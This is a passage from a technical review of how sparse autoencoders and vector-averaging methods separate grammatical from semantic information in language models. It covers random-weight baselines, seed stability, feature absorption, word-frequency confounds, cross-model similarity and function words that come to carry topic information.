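In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on three versions with random weights. The first version was the model before training. For the second, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time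 it occurred, so that no feature could correspond to a particular word.

They then measured how well text labels fit the features. Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model, wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens matched the label. The score is an AUC, where chance is 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Some published examples show how two families could appear without learning.

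| Network | Layer | Label, shortened | Score | Likely family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 24 | The word "vegetables" | 0.96 | semantic |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 12 | Body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.92 | semantic |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 28 | "&" as a conjunction | 1.00 | grammatical |
| Trained weights, noise as input | 8 | Prepositions and articles | 0.53 | grammatical |

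A judge who saw only the labels could sort these four features into two families, even though none of them came from trained layers processing real text. The "hand" feature seems to respond to the token, since several of its examples contain the phrase "on the other hand". Requiring a minimum score would remove the feature for prepositions and articles but keep the other three. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often such labels occur.

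Random layers can produce such features because they preserve much of the structure of their input. Suppose a vector is x = Dz, where z lists a few active components and the columns of D are their directions. A random matrix W turns x into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few components are active, so an SAE can find them again. Real layers are not purely linear, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that a random MLP preserved this sparse structure and may have made it sparser. They leave open whether preserving the structure or making it sparser matters more in full transformers.

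The trained and random networks did differ in how closely their features were tied to single tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy that Andrylie and colleagues used for languages, but calculated it over tokens, so a feature that is active on many different tokens has high entropy. Entropy increased with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. Only the trained models had high-entropy features that still fit their labels well.

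Entropy can help separate surface features from abstract ones, but it does not distinguish semantic features from grammatical ones. A feature for all plural nouns and one for all medical terms would both have high entropy. The noise control also had high entropy, so the measure is useful only alongside a label score or a matched-pair test.

A random-network baseline for the semantic and grammatical split would sort features from trained and random networks by the same procedure. Some features in the random networks would probably be labeled semantic because they respond to content words, and others grammatical because they respond to words like "of". But random networks' features stay tied to tokens, so the share of each kind should change little with depth. The text alone would then not easily explain the growing semantic share that Guo and colleagues found in the first half of GPT-2 XL.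 It could more easily explain the syntactic share, which was the same in the first layer and the middle one.

Matched pairs would make the comparison stricter. A fully random network should have few features that stay active when a sentence is paraphrased in entirely new words. A random network with trained embeddings might have more, because embeddings place words such as "rules" and "regulations" near each other. Comparing the two random networks would show what the embeddings contribute, and comparing both with the trained model would show what the trained layers add. The first comparison matters especially for grammar, since Bondielli and colleagues predicted word class well from embeddings alone.

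### Retraining with another seed

SAE training starts from random values set by a seed, so two runs on the same activations with different seeds can produce different dictionaries. A family of features found in one run might be missing from another.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure this. Their method pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average similarity:

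MCC = max over pairings of (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ · a′ᵢ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′ᵢ‖)

Here n is the number of features, and aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the directions of the paired features. A score of 1 means that the two dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from order, scale and sign. TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations reached about 0.80.

Song and colleagues also cite earlier work in which standard SAEs shared as little as 30% of their features between runs. The 30% is a share of features and the 0.80 is an average similarity, so the two are not directly comparable. They compared the two designs more fairly on artificial data, mixing 16 known features in eight dimensions and scoring how well each SAE recovered them. The TopK SAE scored 0.97 and the standard SAE 0.63, so at least some of the instability depends on the type of SAE.

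An average of 0.80 can hide large differences between features. Every feature could have a partner at 0.80, or three-quarters could recur exactly while the rest have partners at 0.20. If the unstable quarter contained most of the grammatical features, the average would be a poor measure of that family's stability. Song and colleagues report that consistency depends on how frequent a feature is. If rarer features are less stable, features for narrow topics should recur less reliably than features for common grammatical patterns.

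A family of features could also be more stable across runs than the individual features in it. Suppose one run finds two grammatical features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No feature from the first run has a similarity above 0.71 with any feature from the second, but both pairs span the same plane. The sparsity penalty makes such a rotation unlikely when the features are rarely active together. A more realistic case is that one run splits a feature that the other keeps whole.

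To test whether families are stable, researchers could sort each dictionary's features into families independently and check whether paired features fall in the same family. Many pairs can agree by chance. At layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, 41% of features were semantic and 22% syntactic, so semantic features made up 65% of the two groups combined. Random pairs from those groups would agree about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). By also comparing the subspaces that each family covers, researchers could detect families that stay the same while their features split differently.

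Even if the families were stable across runs, that would not prove that the model uses them. The runs are fitted to the same activations and minimise the same loss, so they can produce the same error.

### Splitting and absorption

The number of features in a family also depends on how an SAE divides related information. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines two ways an SAE can do this, using features for a word's first letter.

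In splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A feature for words that start with S could split into one for capital S and one for lowercase s. Chanin and colleagues found this kind of split for the letter L at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b. Both features were easy to interpret, but anyone counting features would count the letter twice.

Absorption, the defect Grindrod illustrated with the name "Lily", occurs when one property always comes with another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose these two properties have perpendicular directions p and c, each of length 1, and the vector for "short" is p + c. With a separate feature for each property, both activities are 1 and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the feature for "short" instead has the direction p + c, it can rebuild the vector by itself. Because p + c has length √2, the penalty falls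 to about 1.41λ with no loss of accuracy.

Chanin and colleagues found a feature at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b that detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), but stayed inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction matched the direction for starting with S only about a fifth as closely as the S feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of first-letter information.

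Removing the "short" feature while the model was naming the word's first letter affected the correct answer much more than removing any other feature. Once the S component had been taken out of the feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter from a feature that a judge would have labelled "short".

First letters are surface properties, but the same process could change the counts of semantic and grammatical features. The following invented dictionaries all describe medical words and plural nouns.

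| Change | Labelled semantic | Labelled grammatical | Semantic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | medicine | plural noun | 50% |
| The topic splits | diseases, drugs, surgery | plural noun | 75% |
| The grammar splits | medicine | plural in "-s", irregular plural, plural after a number | 25% |
| Words absorb the plural | medicine, "surgeons", "vaccines", "patients" | plural noun | 80% |

In the last row, the plural feature is inactive on the three listed words because their own features include the plural direction. A judge who labels those features by topic would count them as semantic, even though they also carry grammatical information. Removing the plural feature would leave the plural information in those words intact, which could make grammatical features look less important than they are.

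Feature splitting could also change the share of semantic features from layer to layer. If the middle layers distinguish more topics, an SAE with a fixed number of features may assign more of them to topics there. The semantic share would then rise even if meaning and grammar were no easier to separate. Common function words can also take up many features, as "the" did in the dictionary that Bhalla and colleagues examined.

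Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity helps reveal these effects but does not remove them. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. First-letter features in sparser SAEs tended to make few false detections but miss many words, while those in less sparse SAEs did the reverse. These features were cleanest when about 25 to 50 SAE features were active per token in the first half of the model, and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal because they varied by letter, but using the same sparsity at every layer may still affect the results.

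Probes provide a better control. To detect splitting, researchers can train a probe on one feature and then add a second. A large improvement suggests that the dictionary has divided the property between them. To detect absorption, they can train a probe on the original activations and look for tokens where it detects a plural but the plural feature is inactive. If another active feature contains the plural direction, and removing that direction affects the model's use of the plural, that feature has probably absorbed the plural.

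### Word frequency

Grammatical words are the most common words, so an apparent grammatical family could instead be a family for frequent tokens. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text and "vaccine" 0.01%. If the reconstruction error is the same size on each occurrence, "the" adds 500 times as much to the total loss as "vaccine" does. Training the SAE therefore strongly favors representing common words precisely, whatever their grammatical role. If the model's vectors also differ by word frequency, features for common and rare words could point in different directions.

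Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, controlled for frequency in a different kind of system, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Their model had about 80 million parameters and eight layers with 1,024 experts each. Its router placed tokens and experts in a shared space and chose the experts closest to each token.

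One test compared three groups of words: function words, the 50 most frequent content words (such as "time" and "city"), and low-frequency content words. If the router sorted by frequency, "time" should be near function words such as "the", but if it sorted by word type, "time" should be near rarer content words. Grouping by word type fit the words' positions better than grouping by frequency at all eight layers, and its advantage tended to grow with depth.

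For a stricter test, Ternovtsii and Bilak chose 15 pairs, each with a function word and a content word whose frequencies differed by less than a factor of two. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which for each token is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. The score is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across the layers, with p < 0.001 at each. For a single token, 0.18 means that its own group is 18% closer than the other, and 0.46 means 46% closer.

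Frequency alone therefore does not explain how this router separates function words from content words. But the matching was approximate, and the sample was small, at 15 pairs. The result is also about routing, and an SAE could still assign its features partly by frequency. The distinction between function words and content words is partly grammatical, so the test does not compare grammatical information with topic information.

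The preprint is also inconsistent about how syntax and semantics vary with depth. According to one section, the early layers handle syntax and the last layers have the most specific semantic functions. In the frequency test, however, syntactic grouping becomes more dominant with depth. The two results may measure different things, since the first describes the words that experts promote and the second describes where the router sends tokens. Neither result distinguishes the middle layers from the rest.

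Researchers could directly test whether frequency explains the split in SAEs by comparing semantic and grammatical features that are active equally often. For example, they could pair a feature for a common topic with one for an equally common sentence pattern, and a feature for a rare technical topic with one for a rare construction. Constructions such as the passive are especially useful because no single frequent word defines them. If semantic and grammatical features were still distinct after this matching, frequency would be a poor explanation for the split.

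### Similarity between models

Evidence from separate models makes it less likely that the geometry of SAE features is purely an accident of training. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired features that were active on the same tokens. They tested whether the paired features had similar geometric relations in both models.

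The study's main measure, SVCCA, reduces each set of feature directions to its main dimensions, then finds the combinations of those dimensions that correlate best between the two sets. Rotating either set doesn't change the score, so the models don't need to use the same coordinates. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9b scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Both layers are near the middle of their models, at 42% and 50% of the depth. Middle layers also matched best between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M.

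In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison between the two Gemma models. The score peaked at 0.73 for layers 14 and 19, was around 0.35 for early layers, and averaged 0.37 for the last layer of the larger model. But the average correlation between the activities of paired features had some of its highest values in early and late layers. Features in those layers can be active on the same tokens without having the same geometric relations to one another.

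These results are evidence against each SAE finding its own arbitrary arrangement. Lan and colleagues also compared a trained Pythia-70M with a version whose weights were random apart from the embeddings. They found very little similarity, which suggests that the text's statistics alone do not produce the match. However, only about 1% of feature pairs passed their filters in that test, compared with typically about 20% in the main experiments. They had also trained these SAEs on much less text than the public ones, so poor training could explain some of the difference.

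SAE training also affected comparisons within a single model. Two SAEs for Pythia-70M, trained with different seeds on the smaller amount of text, had an average similarity of 0.376 at the same layer. In a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories, two SAEs with different seeds scored 0.94 after similar filtering. A low score between models can therefore reflect weak SAEs rather than a difference between the models.

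High similarity in the middle layers does not show that there are two families of features. Lan and colleagues removed feature pairs whose strongest tokens were punctuation, spaces or padding, because these pairs greatly lowered the similarity scores. They also tested groups of features for concepts such as time, emotions and countries, but no grammatical groups. Their results may therefore show only where models organise concepts most similarly, and not how they organise grammar.

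Two models can also share a geometry that has no division between meaning and grammar. If their features formed identical, evenly spread clouds, the models would still score 1. Son and colleagues also tested only semantic groups. To compare the semantic and grammatical families, researchers would need to find the grammatical features in both models and check whether one model's grammatical features match the other's grammatical features better than the other's semantic ones. They could then test whether the angle between the two families is similar in both models and widest in the middle layers.

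### Running the controls together

Passing one control does not rule out the other explanations. For example, word frequencies are the same for every seed, so a split based on frequency could recur in every run. A convincing study would therefore use the same procedure throughout. It could sort features with matched pairs that share few words, then measure how many features respond to both meaning and grammar and how far apart the semantic and grammatical subspaces are. Repeating this at every layer would show how the separation changes with depth.

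| Comparison | If the model separates the families | If the method creates the split |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and random weights | Only the trained model shows greater separation in the middle | The profiles are similar |
| Several seeds | Paired features usually stay in the same family | Agreement is near chance |
| Several dictionary sizes and sparsities | Counts may change, but the separation remains | The separation depends on the setting |
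| Features of equal frequency | The families remain distinct | The distinction mostly disappears |
| Models trained separately | Each family matches its counterpart | The families do not correspond |

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities also requires probes on the original activations, because absorption can affect every dictionary. Even if all the results suggested that the split comes from the model, they would show only that semantic and grammatical features are separable, not that the model uses them for different tasks.

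With two sets of weights, three seeds and two dictionary sizes, the main experiments would need 12 full sets of SAEs. Heap and colleagues needed about an hour on one high-end graphics processor for each version of Pythia-160M, with an SAE at every layer, so 12 sets would take about half a day. For Pythia-6.9B, they needed 70 hours per version with an SAE at every fourth layer, so 12 sets would take 35 days on the same processor. The larger model would be the more important test, because its label scores failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

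## Separating meaning and structure without an autoencoder

Most of these controls are necessary only when researchers study a model through an SAE. Acevedo and colleagues, whose matched sentences appeared in the first section, instead average the model's own vectors. If many sentences share a structure but differ in topic, averaging their vectors should cancel most of the topic information and keep what the structure contributes. Similarly, averaging the vectors of one sentence's translations should keep its meaning. Researchers using this method don't have to choose a dictionary size or sparsity penalty, or write labels, but the results depend heavily on which sentences they choose.

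### Building the averages

Acevedo and colleagues asked Gemini for 250 part-of-speech templates of six to ten words, and then for up to 100 sentences per template. They dropped templates that produced unnatural sentences or fewer than five sentences, which left 2,098 sentences in 96 templates. Gemini and ChatGPT then wrote a structural twin for each sentence, with the same template but an unrelated meaning. On average, a twin shares about 10% of its words with the original.

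The syntactic average for "We must carefully observe the rules" is the mean vector of all the twins that share its template, such as "We can barely see the stars" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers". The average excludes the original sentence's vector, so removing the average cannot simply remove that vector from itself.

To capture meaning, Acevedo and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each sentence with a different structure, and they discarded pairs that shared too many words. They also had language models translate the sentences into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and fluent speakers checked at least 50 translations in each language. The semantic average is the mean of the six translations' vectors and leaves out the English original and paraphrase.

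To remove an average from a sentence, they subtract the sentence vector's projection onto that average, using the same formula as for ablating a direction. If the sentence vector X is (3, 4) and the syntactic average S is (2, 0), then X · S is 6 and ‖S‖² is 4, so the projection is 6/4 times S, or (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 4), which has no component along S and is otherwise the same as X. The length of S doesn't affect the result, so an average of (10, 0) would also leave (0, 4).

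Subtracting S itself would work less well. It would turn (3, 4) into (1, 4), leaving a third of the original component along S. A sentence with no component along S, such as (0, 4), would become (−2, 4). If S were also subtracted from a paraphrase, the subtraction would make the two sentences look more alike. Acevedo and colleagues saw this spurious similarity when they subtracted a Spanish translation's vector from both sentences in each paraphrase pair.

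Each sentence has several token vectors, so they also had to combine these into one. They either concatenated the vectors of the last few tokens, which preserves their order, or averaged them, which discards it. They used the last six tokens for structure and the last three for meaning, because the shortest sentences in each set had only that many tokens.

### Comparing neighbourhoods

The similarity measure tests whether the originals and the twins are arranged in the same way, not whether each sentence is close to its twin. If sentence 2 is the original nearest to sentence 1, for example, the procedure ranks all the twins by their distance from twin 1 and records twin 2's rank. If structure shapes the arrangement, sentences 1 and 2 probably have similar templates. Their twins do too, so twin 2 should rank near the top.

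With N pairs, the score is

Similarity = 1 − (1/N²) (Σᵢ rᵢ + Σᵢ r′ᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the rank the procedure finds for sentence i when it starts from the originals, and r′ᵢ is the rank when it starts from the twins. The score is close to 1 if nearest neighbours always correspond and close to 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. With 2,000 pairs, unrelated arrangements give an average rank of about 1,000. An average rank of 300 in both directions gives a score of 0.7. The score could also be 0.7 if 70% of the neighbours corresponded perfectly and the other 30% were random, so it is not a percentage of correct matches.

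The measure depends only on the order of distances, so shifting, rotating or enlarging one set of vectors does not change it. When Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the pairs, the similarity was about 0 at every layer.

Information Imbalance measures how well one set of vectors predicts another. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) applied it to translated passages from novels. The original measure has a direction, because one set can predict the other better than the reverse. For example, if y = x², knowing x determines y, but knowing y doesn't determine the sign of x. The symmetrical version used to separate meaning from structure gives a single score, so it doesn't show which set predicts the other better.

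### Structure at every depth, meaning in the middle

The main results come from DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. With concatenated tokens, the similarity between originals and structural twins was above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging the tokens lowered the similarity, as expected if word order matters, but it stayed above 0.4 at every layer.

The similarity between paraphrases, by contrast, was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it clearly fell again only at the last layer. Averaging the tokens raised this similarity, probably because paraphrases express the same content in a different order.

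The flat profile for structure counts against the replacement hypothesis, since structure should fade with depth if meaning replaced it. But it does not show that every layer represents sentence structure. The first layers can score high from word classes alone, because concatenation lines up verb with verb and determiner with determiner. Bondielli and colleagues could identify word classes from input embeddings, before any layer had combined words into a sentence. Twins may also share words such as "the" in the same positions.

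The difference between a template and a parse tree matters here. Acevedo and colleagues checked examples of all their templates and found that each usually corresponded to one structure, so ambiguous sentences like the one about the mango probably had little effect. The harder problem is that a model could match the templates without computing which words belong together.

Parse trees are hard to use in place of an autoencoder. A well-known 2019 method by Hewitt and Manning is meant to recover a sentence's parse tree from the distances between its word vectors. But *banana exporting casino imprisoned neutron semantically boggling syntactic probes* objects that the vectors for "green" and "tree" may be close because the words are related in meaning, not because one modifies the other. If the method detected only structure, it should find the same relation between the words in "consular tree"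 as in "green tree".

The twins could also be nonsense sentences. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) keep a template fixed while replacing its words with synonyms, antonyms or words that make no sense together, such as "Common Jell-O orbits that". Averaging nonsense sentences might cancel meaning more completely than averaging sensible ones. It would also help with the problem the paper studies, that models can learn to associate a template with a particular domain.

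The low initial similarity between paraphrases has a partly mechanical explanation too. The last three words of "We must carefully observe the rules" are "observe the rules", while its paraphrase ends in "followed with care". In the first layers, the vectors for these words contain little besides the words themselves, so the two endings have almost nothing in common. The similarity can rise only after attention has brought in information from the rest of each sentence.

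Short endings are unlikely to explain the whole rise, given the results of the earlier study. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues compared passages of 40 to 80 tokens with their translations, and averaged over up to 20 tokens or more. Translations still predicted each other best in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3, around 60% of the way through. The pattern across layers was similar for English paired with Spanish, Italian, German, French and Dutch. For Hungarian it had the same shape but was weaker.

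A comparison with image models suggests that the training task helps determine the depth at which semantic content peaks. In image-gpt-large, which predicts an image piece by piece, representations of pictures showing the same kind of object were most similar at about 42% of the depth. In DinoV2, whose last layer provides representations for other tasks, they were most similar at the end. A model that predicts the next piece of its input may need its last layers for that prediction, which would push the semantic peak towards the middle.

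However, the position of the semantic peak varies between models. Acevedo and colleagues repeated the experiment with two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. Structural similarity looked much the same in all three models. Qwen2-7b also had a semantic profile like DeepSeek-V3's, with its peak in the central layers, but in Gemma3-12b semantic similarity peaked much earlier and then dropped to its lowest point in the network.

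### Do the averages contain what they should?

Removing a sentence's own syntactic average greatly reduced its structural similarity to the twins, and removing its own semantic average greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mainly in the central layers. Because removing any average can reduce similarity, Acevedo and colleagues also removed averages from other, randomly chosen sentences. For paraphrases, this reduced similarity less than removing the sentence's own average.

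The control was less successful for structure. With averaged tokens, random syntactic averages did less damage than the correct ones at every layer. With concatenated tokens, they did less damage only in the early and late layers, because their effect in the middle layers was unusually strong. The test is therefore least specific in the middle layers, which matter most for the claim. Acevedo and colleagues leave open why the random averages have such a strong effect there. Perhaps all the syntactic averages in those layers share some component that has little to do with any particular template.

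They also calculated how much of each sentence vector's squared length lies along its semantic and syntactic averages. The syntactic part was larger in the early layers, and the semantic part was larger in the central layers, where the two together accounted for at most about 40%. The rest may include meaning and structure that a simple average misses, as well as information that is neither semantic nor syntactic. After the researchers subtracted the overall mean vector, the two averages were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.1.

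The syntactic and semantic parts also appeared at different times in Pythia-6.9b, whose developers published copies of the model from different stages of training. The syntactic averages captured up to about half of the squared length very early in training, while the semantic part built up gradually and later. A split that arose only from the choice of test sentences would not obviously produce two different learning curves. But the difference in timing could also reflect frequency, since frequent patterns are easier to learn than rare ones, and a determiner followed by a noun is far more frequent than any topic.

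The translations in the semantic average, like those in the Serbian study, share some grammar as well as meaning. "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas" has a plural noun, like its English original, so averaging would preserve the plural. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence for this in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained SAEs on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, halfway through each model, and trained probes for number, gender, tense and similar properties in 23 languages. For each property and language, they selected the 32 features with the most influence on the probe. Two languages shared up to half of these features, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

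Related languages may also share some grammar more strongly. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) found that, across 57 languages, those with similar syntax share more of the units that respond to subject–verb agreement. Spanish, Italian and German make up half of each semantic average, and all three resemble English more than Turkish, Arabic or Chinese do. Comparing averages of only the three European languages with averages of only the other three would be a useful check.

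### Removing one and measuring the other

Acevedo and colleagues then removed each average and measured the other kind of similarity. Removing the semantic average from originals and twins left their structural similarity largely intact, and removing a random semantic average had a similarly small effect. Removing the syntactic average from the originals had a larger effect, noticeably reducing their similarity to paraphrases. This reduction was greater than with a random syntactic average, but the score stayed well above chance.

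The loss of semantic similarity was greatest in the central layers. Under the branching hypothesis, removing either semantic or grammatical features should damage the other kind less as the two families separate. The result suggests the opposite, but paraphrase similarity is also highest in the central layers, so there is more of it to lose.

Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing meaning leaves a sentence's structure in place, whereas removing structure may also remove information that the meaning depends on, such as where a noun stands in relation to the verb. But "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same template, so they would have the same syntactic average. That average can contain only what sentences with the template have in common, so it cannot include the difference between these two.

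A simpler possibility is that the syntactic averages contain some meaning. Every twin of "We must carefully observe the rules" has a modal verb, an adverb and a plural object, so they all describe someone who can, should or will do something to several things in a certain way. The twins share number and tense, two of the borderline cases from the first section. Removing what they share would therefore take out part of the original sentence's meaning.

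The asymmetry could also come from the similarity measure. The prompt for the paraphrases suggested changes such as turning passives into actives. If ChatGPT often did this, two passive originals would be near each other partly because they share a grammatical voice, and so would their active paraphrases. The measure would count that agreement as semantic similarity. Removing the syntactic average would then lower the score even if it left the meaning untouched.

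The two probes in the same paper fit this explanation better than the others. One is a classifier trained on the twins to identify which of the 96 templates a sentence has. The other tests whether a sentence's own paraphrase is among the three closest to it out of all the paraphrases. Each figure is the best result at any layer.

| Removed from the sentence | DeepSeek-V3, template | DeepSeek-V3, paraphrase | Qwen2-7b, template | Qwen2-7b, paraphrase | Gemma3-12b, template | Gemma3-12b, paraphrase |
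|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Its semantic average | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Its syntactic average | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| A random semantic average | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| A random syntactic average | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Removing the syntactic average made paraphrases easier to find in all three models, which is evidence against the idea that it destroys meaning. Structure may have been interfering with the search, because the right paraphrase is designed to have a different structure from the original, while many wrong candidates may happen to have a similar one. The increases are small in two of the models, and each figure comes from a single run.

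On these probes, removing the semantic average harms only paraphrase search, and removing the syntactic average harms only template identification. This double dissociation supports separability, the second level of evidence, more strongly than the similarity scores do. It does not show that the separation occurs in the middle layers, because the best results after different removals may come from different layers.

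The two removals were not equally thorough. Random guessing would find the paraphrase among the top three less than 1% of the time, so a score of 0.66 means that most of the usable meaning remains. Removing only part of the meaning makes it easier to preserve the structure.

Structural information may remain even though template accuracy drops to 0.01. Removing a sentence's syntactic average requires knowing its template. The classifier learned its templates from the same twins that make up the average, so the removal deletes the direction the classifier learned to use. In the worked example, the remaining vector (0, 4) is perpendicular to (2, 0). One could in principle identify the template by checking which of the 96 averages is perpendicular to the remaining vector. A more demanding test would remove the same directions from every sentence, whatever its template, as methods that learn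 whole syntactic and semantic subspaces do.

Neither the similarity scores nor the probes measure how the model uses the information. Acevedo and colleagues did not remove the averages while DeepSeek-V3 was generating text, and they leave such interventions to future work. They note that easier separation of structure would fit the view of syntax as an autonomous module. But the two measures gave opposite results, so this connection is tentative at best, and a module in the linguists' sense would also need to perform a function of its own.

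### Function words that take on meaning

*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) looks at single tokens rather than sentence averages, which hide what happens to individual words. It compares content words with three classes of function words: determiners, pronouns and adpositions (such as "in" and "of"). A function word by itself carries almost no information about a text's topic, so if the topic can later be read from its vector, the model must have added that information from other words.

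Vallisa and colleagues tested this on 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties, such as oncology and cardiology. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the abstracts, and a clinician checked the labels. For each abstract and layer, the researchers averaged the vectors of the content words and the function words separately. They then trained a classifier to predict the specialty from each average. Always guessing oncology, the largest specialty, would be right about 16% of the time.

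Content words predicted the specialty well from the earliest layers, since a word such as "tumor" strongly indicates it. Function words were much less predictive in those layers. Around layer 19, accuracy rose for both groups, but much more steeply for function words, until they were almost as informative as content words. In one of the two models, ModernBERT, the rise coincided with a change in the set of words whose vectors were close to those of determiners. Vallisa and colleagues interpret this as a function word taking on the meaning of the phrase it belongs to.

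Like BERT, both models in this experiment are encoders, which let each token draw on the words before and after it. Llama, Gemma and the other models that generate text are decoders, where each token can draw only on the words before it. In a decoder, the representation of "the" in "the tumor" cannot contain information from "tumor". It could still contain information about the topic from earlier sentences, but Vallisa and colleagues did not test this because the restriction to preceding words would have made the results harder to interpret.

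The other encoder, bigbird-roberta-large, has 24 layers, so the sharp rise at layer 19 is nearly 80% of the way through. That is outside the middle layers as this report defines them.

Averaging may also make function words look more informative than they are individually. Suppose the topic shifts each function word's vector by 0.25 along some direction, while other influences vary randomly by about 1. The topic is then hard to identify from a single word. In the average of 64 words, the random variation shrinks to about 0.125, half the size of the shift. The result shows that function words carry the topic collectively, and a test on single tokens would show how much each one carries.

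Decoders provide some evidence. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) combined a single token's vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the result. The lower the loss, the more the token's vectors reveal about its context. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners and punctuation gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst. Because the method combines all the layers, it does not show at which layers the context enters.

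Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted function words from test questions. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 43.0% to 36.5% when they deleted common function words, and to 41.5% when they deleted only articles. This shows that deleting the words hurts performance, but not that the model uses them to store context. Deletion also makes the text ungrammatical and unlike the training data, and deleting some common function words can change the meaning. When GPT-4o deleted only words it judged dispensable, accuracy still fell to 40.3%.

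Adding tokens avoids some of these problems. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that inserting commas at clause boundaries made predictions degrade less over 40 to 80 tokens, but matched content words did not have the same benefit. The position of the commas mattered more than their number. Punctuation may therefore help a model retain context, although commas at clause boundaries also make sentences easier to parse.

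If the vectors of function words carry information about the topic, a token's class does not determine what kind of information its vector holds. A judge could therefore mistake a topic feature that is most active on "the" or "of" for a grammatical feature, as with the slow features of Luo and colleagues.

Nor do the two classes of words become indistinguishable. Vallisa and colleagues tried to tell them apart using only the geometry around each token, without giving the classifier the word or its vector. One of their two measures is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which nearby vectors vary. They estimate it by counting a token's neighbours within a certain radius, shrinking the radius, and counting again:

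d = ln(k_small / k_large) / ln τ

Here k_large and k_small are the average numbers of neighbours before and after the radius shrinks by a factor of τ. If halving the radius leaves a quarter of the neighbours, d is 2, and if it leaves one in 1,024, d is 10. The estimates for function words tended to rise and fall at earlier layers than those for content words. The other measure is how much a token's nearest neighbours change between layers.

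To classify individual tokens, the researchers used a related estimate of the dimension around each one. A classifier given both measures from all layers of four models (two encoders and two decoders) separated function words from content words with 88% accuracy, compared with 59% when they shuffled each token's measurements. Accuracy was about 80% with one model at a time. Identifying the exact word class was harder, with 53% accuracy across seven classes even with all four models.

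The representations of a determiner and a noun can thus change differently across the layers and still both end up encoding the topic. Sorting tokens into function words and content words captures a real grammatical distinction, but it would misclassify some of the model's semantic information as grammatical. A feature that activates on a function word therefore needs the same matched-pair test as any other feature.

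## What each kind of feature does in the model's computation

The averages show that a model's vectors contain partly separable information about structure and meaning. Researchers study how the model uses this information by tracing one computation from the input words to the output word. The best-studied grammatical example is subject–verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", so it has to register that "keys" is plural, carry that information to the end of the phrase, and ignore the singular "cabinet".

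Number on the noun is one of the borderline cases from the first section, but on the verb it is purely grammatical, since "are" only repeats the number of the plural noun.

### From a plural noun to a plural verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced grammatical number through Pythia-70m, a six-layer model. They trained SAEs on the embeddings, the output of every attention layer and MLP, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Their test sentences came in pairs that differed only in the number of one noun, such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park".

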